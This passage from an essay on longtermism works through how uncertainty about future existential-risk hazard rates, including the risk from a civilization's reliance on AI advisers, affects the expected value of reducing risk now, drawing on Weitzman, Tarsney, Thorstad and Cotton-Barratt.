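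The difference also affects the value of acting today. If each of two perilous centuries carries a 20% risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1,600v. Using the average later hazard would give only 1.8v, slightly more than the 1.6v it is worth if the later hazard is certain to be 1%.

Published estimates of extinction risk raise the same issue. Ng thinks the Stern Review's figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that someone who finds both estimates equally credible should end up much closer to Ng's. Rates of 0.1% and 0.01% a year give expected lifespans of 1,000 and 10,000 years, which average 5,500 years. The average of the two rates, 0.055%, gives an expected lifespan of about 1,800 years.

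### Weitzman on uncertain discount rates

This mathematics comes from the economics of long-term projects. A discount rate of r reduces the weight of a benefit t years away to e^(−rt), just as a hazard of r reduces the chance that anyone will be alive to enjoy it. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proposed that when nobody knows the right rate for the distant future, we should average the discount factors, e^(−rt), instead of the rates.

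If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the average discount factor after 100 years is 0.184, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7%. After 400 years, the corresponding rate is 1.2%. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would make a benefit 100 years away seem a tenth as important as it is.

Weitzman proved that the effective rate at any moment is a weighted average of the possible rates, where the weight on each is proportional to its probability times its discount factor. The weights on high rates shrink fastest, so the effective rate approaches the lowest of the possible rates. If each possible rate is constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates under these weights, so it keeps falling as long as more than one rate has weight.

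Economists have questioned Weitzman's criterion for choosing investments, which accepts every project with a positive expected net present value. *Should we discount the far-distant future at its lowest possible rate?* calls the criterion arbitrary, but finds Weitzman's claim that the discount rate falls towards the lowest possible one qualitatively correct in an economy where people dislike risk. An investor who goes by expected future value gets the opposite result, a rate that rises towards the highest possible one. This dispute does not affect hazards, because the chance of surviving to a given date is the average of the chances under each possible hazard.

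Weitzman's result limits one argument against longtermism. *High risk, low reward* suggests that high existential risk could replace pure time preference, the view that benefits matter less only because they come later. Critics could then discount the far future because humanity may not survive to see it. But if the hazard rate is uncertain, the discount rate falls over time, and for very distant centuries it depends almost entirely on the lowest hazard rate with nonzero probability.

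### What survivors should believe

Weitzman's weights are also the probabilities that a civilization relying on AI advisers should give to each possible hazard rate after surviving for a time t. The table shows these probabilities for the example above.

| Safe centuries so far | Chance of getting this far | Probability of the low hazard | Estimated hazard for the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
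| 0 | 100% | 10% | 0.90% |
| 10 | 91% | 10.9% | 0.89% |
| 100 | 43% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 500 | 10.6% | 94% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 99.96% | 0.0005% |

After 500 safe centuries, the estimated hazard is a sixteenth of its original value, although no adviser has improved and the true hazard has not changed. A government would be wrong to credit its safety programme with the decline. People learn very little from the early centuries, since ten safe centuries raise the probability of the low hazard by less than one percentage point.

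The table assumes that the hazard is constant in both cases, although a clean record could also hide a rising one.

### Tarsney's test of longtermism

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines whether uncertainty about the far future defeats the case for trying to improve it. The paper compares two uses of $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

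Tarsney deliberately chooses a low figure for the size of that increase. If all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, it could surely raise its chances by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance of survival by two in 100 trillion.

Later events can cancel this benefit. A civilization saved today may perish later, or another intelligent species may eventually replace one that died out. Tarsney combines both possibilities into a constant annual rate r, which acts like a discount rate on everything after the first thousand years.

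The result depends heavily on whether people settle space. If they expand in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, the work on existential risk does more good than the health programmes as long as r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% per century. If they stay on Earth and each year has the same value as today, r must be below about 0.00012% per century. An adviser hazard of 1% per century would make the existential risk work about three times as valuable as the health programmes in the settlement model, but about one eight-thousandth as valuable in the Earth model.

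Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that settlers would not move on immediately from each new planet. If they took a thousand years to fill one before travelling five light years to the next, the highest acceptable hazard would fall to about 0.145% per century. The health programmes would then be a better choice than advisers with a 1% hazard.

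All of these thresholds depend on r being known. Tarsney thinks it is overconfident to put the probability of large-scale space settlement below one in a thousand. He thinks the same about the probability that r is at most one in a million per year if settlement happens. Multiplying these two minimums gives a one-in-a-million chance that both are true. Even if r is a much higher 0.1% a year in all other cases, that chance makes the existential risk work at least 47 times as valuable as the health programmes.

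### Whether there is any chance of a very safe arrangement

Cotton-Barratt, who proposed the sail example, reasons in a similar way. His argument has four steps:

1. Either some arrangement that people could reach would make existential risk very low, or there is no such arrangement.
2. If there is none, the future will almost certainly not be very large, whatever anyone does today.
3. If there is one, people will probably put serious effort into finding it, so they have a real chance of reaching it.
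4. Anyone who cares about the total value of the future should therefore ask whether there is any chance of reaching such an arrangement, and not whether reaching it is likely.

The third step is the most open to dispute. Cotton-Barratt thinks a critic would have to show either that no safe arrangement exists or that people are extremely unlikely to reach one, and he doubts that anyone could be confident of either. He bases this doubt partly on error-correcting codes, which also support the feasibility estimates in *AGI and Lock-in*. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes a similar view from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, that it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving a billion years. A 1% chance of lasting that long implies an expected future of at least 100,000 centuries.

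Thorstad has answered a similar argument from a reader on the EA Forum. He accepts that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils hypothesis would give existential risk reduction astronomical value. But he denies that this settles the matter. If the best longtermist projects seem 10¹⁵ times better than the alternatives, a credence of one in 100,000 removes five of the fifteen zeros. Doubts about the moral theory and the possibility that the future will be bad may each remove another. He suggests that uncertainty about the time of perils alone might remove three to ten.

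How much this matters depends on how large the original figure is. Dividing Tarsney's figure of 47 by 100 would bring it below 1. Tarsney also considers a future in which computers powered by whole stars run enormous numbers of happy simulated minds. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of this, if people settle space, raises the figure to about 160 billion, which would stay above 1 even if divided by 10 billion. But most of that value depends on a combination of assumptions with a joint probability of one in a trillion.

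Thorstad also insists that the hypothesis requires risk to fall by several orders of magnitude and never rise again. If the hazard is one in a million in most centuries but returns to 20% in every hundredth one, the expected future is about 500 centuries instead of a million. A civilization that replaced its AI advisers with an untested design every ten thousand years might face this pattern of risk.

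If people rely permanently on AI advice, a very long future requires both the advisers and everything else to be very safe. If each independently has a 10% chance of a one-in-a-million hazard per century and otherwise a hazard of 1%, the chance that both are low is 1%. The expected future is then about 5,000 centuries, compared with about 100,000 without the advisers' hazard. The loss is smaller if good institutions tend to make both hazards low together. With perfect correlation, the expected future is about 50,000 centuries.

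Thorstad's most important reply is that the burden of proof lies with those who expect existential risk to rise sharply, fall almost to nothing and then stay there forever, because few quantities in nature do this. Without an argument for the hypothesis, he would give it less than one chance in a million, and perhaps less than one in a billion. He later criticized longtermists for assigning a modest probability to a bold claim and then relying on the size of the stakes to complete the argument. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, one of those he criticized, replied that he was making a point about how expected value works, and that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. Chappell finds Shulman's reasons for expecting stability fairly plausible.

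Another reader argued that most of the surprise comes from the claim that risk is high now, since humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. If risk has risen, the reader said, it could either stay high or fall again, and neither is obviously far more likely. After others pointed out that risk might also oscillate or drift, the reader conceded that general considerations could make a lasting fall quite unlikely, but perhaps not less likely than one in a thousand.

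Thorstad is right that a probability needs reasons, but this also applies to a probability as low as one in a billion. There are some arguments that the hazard from AI advisers is low, such as error correction and rising spending on safety. Each has serious gaps, especially about misadvice, but a critic would have to be almost certain that none of those gaps can be closed to put the chance that any of the arguments succeeds below one in a million.

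### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Some philosophers think expected value reasoning goes wrong when it lets tiny chances of enormous benefits outweigh everything else, a problem they call fanaticism. Tarsney proposes a rough test for this, which is to remove the best and worst outcomes of each option, starting with the most extreme, until the preferred option changes, and see how much probability has been removed. Removing a probability of one in 10¹⁸ might be enough to reverse the preference for existential risk work on pessimistic assumptions, but on more optimistic ones it might take one in 100 million or more.

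The 10% chance in the example above is not tiny in this sense. If humanity as a whole cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%, there is a 0.16% chance that the reduction both prevents a catastrophe and leads to the low-hazard future. People buy insurance against less likely events. For a single donor who gives $1 million, Tarsney's low estimate implies a corresponding chance of about two in 10¹⁵, mostly because the donor's share of the work is so small.

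It therefore matters whether the test applies to one person's contribution or to the whole project. One donor's gift may also have little chance of deciding whether a large vaccination campaign succeeds, but that is no reason to call the campaign fanatical. The worry about fanaticism is more serious if the project itself would succeed only if several improbable assumptions were all true. Tarsney thinks that even someone who rejects fanaticism should probably prioritize existential risk when it has the higher expected value, but regards the case as borderline.

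### The choice of prior near zero

The example allows only two hazard rates. In reality, people would have to spread their probability over a continuous range of rates, and the answer depends on how much they place near zero. Nobody has data to settle how much that should be.

Suppose every hazard between one in a million and 1% per century is equally likely. The expected future is then about 920 centuries, and lowering the bottom of the range to one in ten billion raises it only to about 1,840. Suppose instead that each tenfold range is equally likely, so that a hazard between 0.01% and 0.1% has the same probability as one between 0.1% and 1%. The expected future is then about 109,000 centuries with the original minimum and 540 million with the lower one. Either assumption could be taken to express ignorance about the hazard.

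If the range of equally likely hazards extends to zero, the expected future is infinite. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* describes a similar result in climate economics. If the rate at which people discount future welfare is uncertain, even an infinitesimal probability density near zero can make the expected harm from warming approach infinity.

A limit on how long humanity can last makes its expected future finite. Suppose the limit is ten million centuries, or a billion years. If all hazards from zero to 1% per century are equally likely, the expected future is about 1,200 centuries. If each tenfold range from 1% down to one in ten billion is equally likely, it is about four million centuries. The limit makes the disagreement between the two estimates much smaller, but they still differ by a factor of more than 3,000, entirely because of the choice of prior.

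*High risk, low reward* gives further reasons for caution about infinite value. Humanity can only ever reach a finite region of space, so it may be unable to create infinite value. Philosophers also have not settled how to make decisions when infinite value is possible.

### Whether today's action creates the safe future

Preventing a catastrophe this century lets humanity benefit if the advisers of later centuries turn out to be safe, though it does not make them any safer. In the example, this possibility makes a one-tenth cut in today's risk worth 1,600v, but only because today's risk is 20% whether the later hazard is high or low.

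Today's risk and the later hazard might be connected, since careful governments and good engineers could keep both low. Suppose that in the safe case this century's risk and the next century's are only 0.2% each, while in the dangerous case they are still 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 21v, because most of the catastrophes this prevents are in worlds that would have a short future anyway. Multiplying the average risk today by the average value of the future would give about 1,480v, roughly 70 times too much. Thorstad criticizes an influential estimate of the benefits of biosecurity for a similar mistake. The estimate treats the number of catastrophes and the number of future lives as separate quantities, although riskier futures contain fewer lives.

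Other actions might make the low hazard more likely. Raising its probability from 10% to 11% would be worth about 6,400v in the original example, four times as much as the cut in today's risk. Research could do this by finding a reliable way to correct each new generation of advisers. But if the hazard depends on a fact that nobody can change, such as whether any method could work, research can only reveal which hazard people face. Any improvement would also have to last, and Thorstad doubts that it would.

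### When a lasting hazard defeats astronomical value

The next table gives the value of cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth when the perils last two centuries. After that, the hazard is 1% per century unless the low hazard is the true one. Every century has the same value.

| Probability of the low hazard | Low hazard of 0.01% | Low hazard of 0.0001% | Low hazard of 0.000001% |
|---|---|---|---|
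| 10% | 17v | 1,600v | 160,000v |
| 1% | 3.2v | 162v | 16,000v |
| 0.01% | 1.6v | 3.2v | 162v |
| 0.0001% | 1.6v | 1.6v | 3.2v |

If the hazard per century has a probability q of being some low value ℓ, that possibility adds about q/ℓ centuries to the expected future. It makes a substantial difference only if q is at least about 100 times ℓ. If "astronomical" means at least 1,000v, the probability must be about 6% or more for a hazard of one in a million, but only about 0.06% for a hazard of one in 100 million.

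In this model, an adviser hazard that is probably 1% therefore defeats the astronomical value thesis only if very low hazards are very improbable, or if people are right to discount such small probabilities. The probability of a low hazard has to shrink at least as fast as the hazard itself. Otherwise, ever safer and less likely futures keep adding more to the total expected value.

Limiting the horizon to a billion years makes the thesis easier to defeat. Even a one-in-a-million chance of perfect safety would add only ten expected centuries, which raises the value of the cut by 0.16v. Thorstad's concession about one-in-a-million chances therefore depends on a longer horizon or on later centuries being worth far more than this one. If later centuries are worth enough, a constant 1% hazard may not defeat the thesis in the first place.

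Discounting small probabilities defeats the thesis only if the threshold is high enough. Someone who ignores every hazard with a probability below one in a thousand would value the cut at 1.6v in the bottom two rows of the table. The top two rows would not change, so this person would still have to decide whether the chance of very safe advisers is closer to one in a hundred or one in a million.
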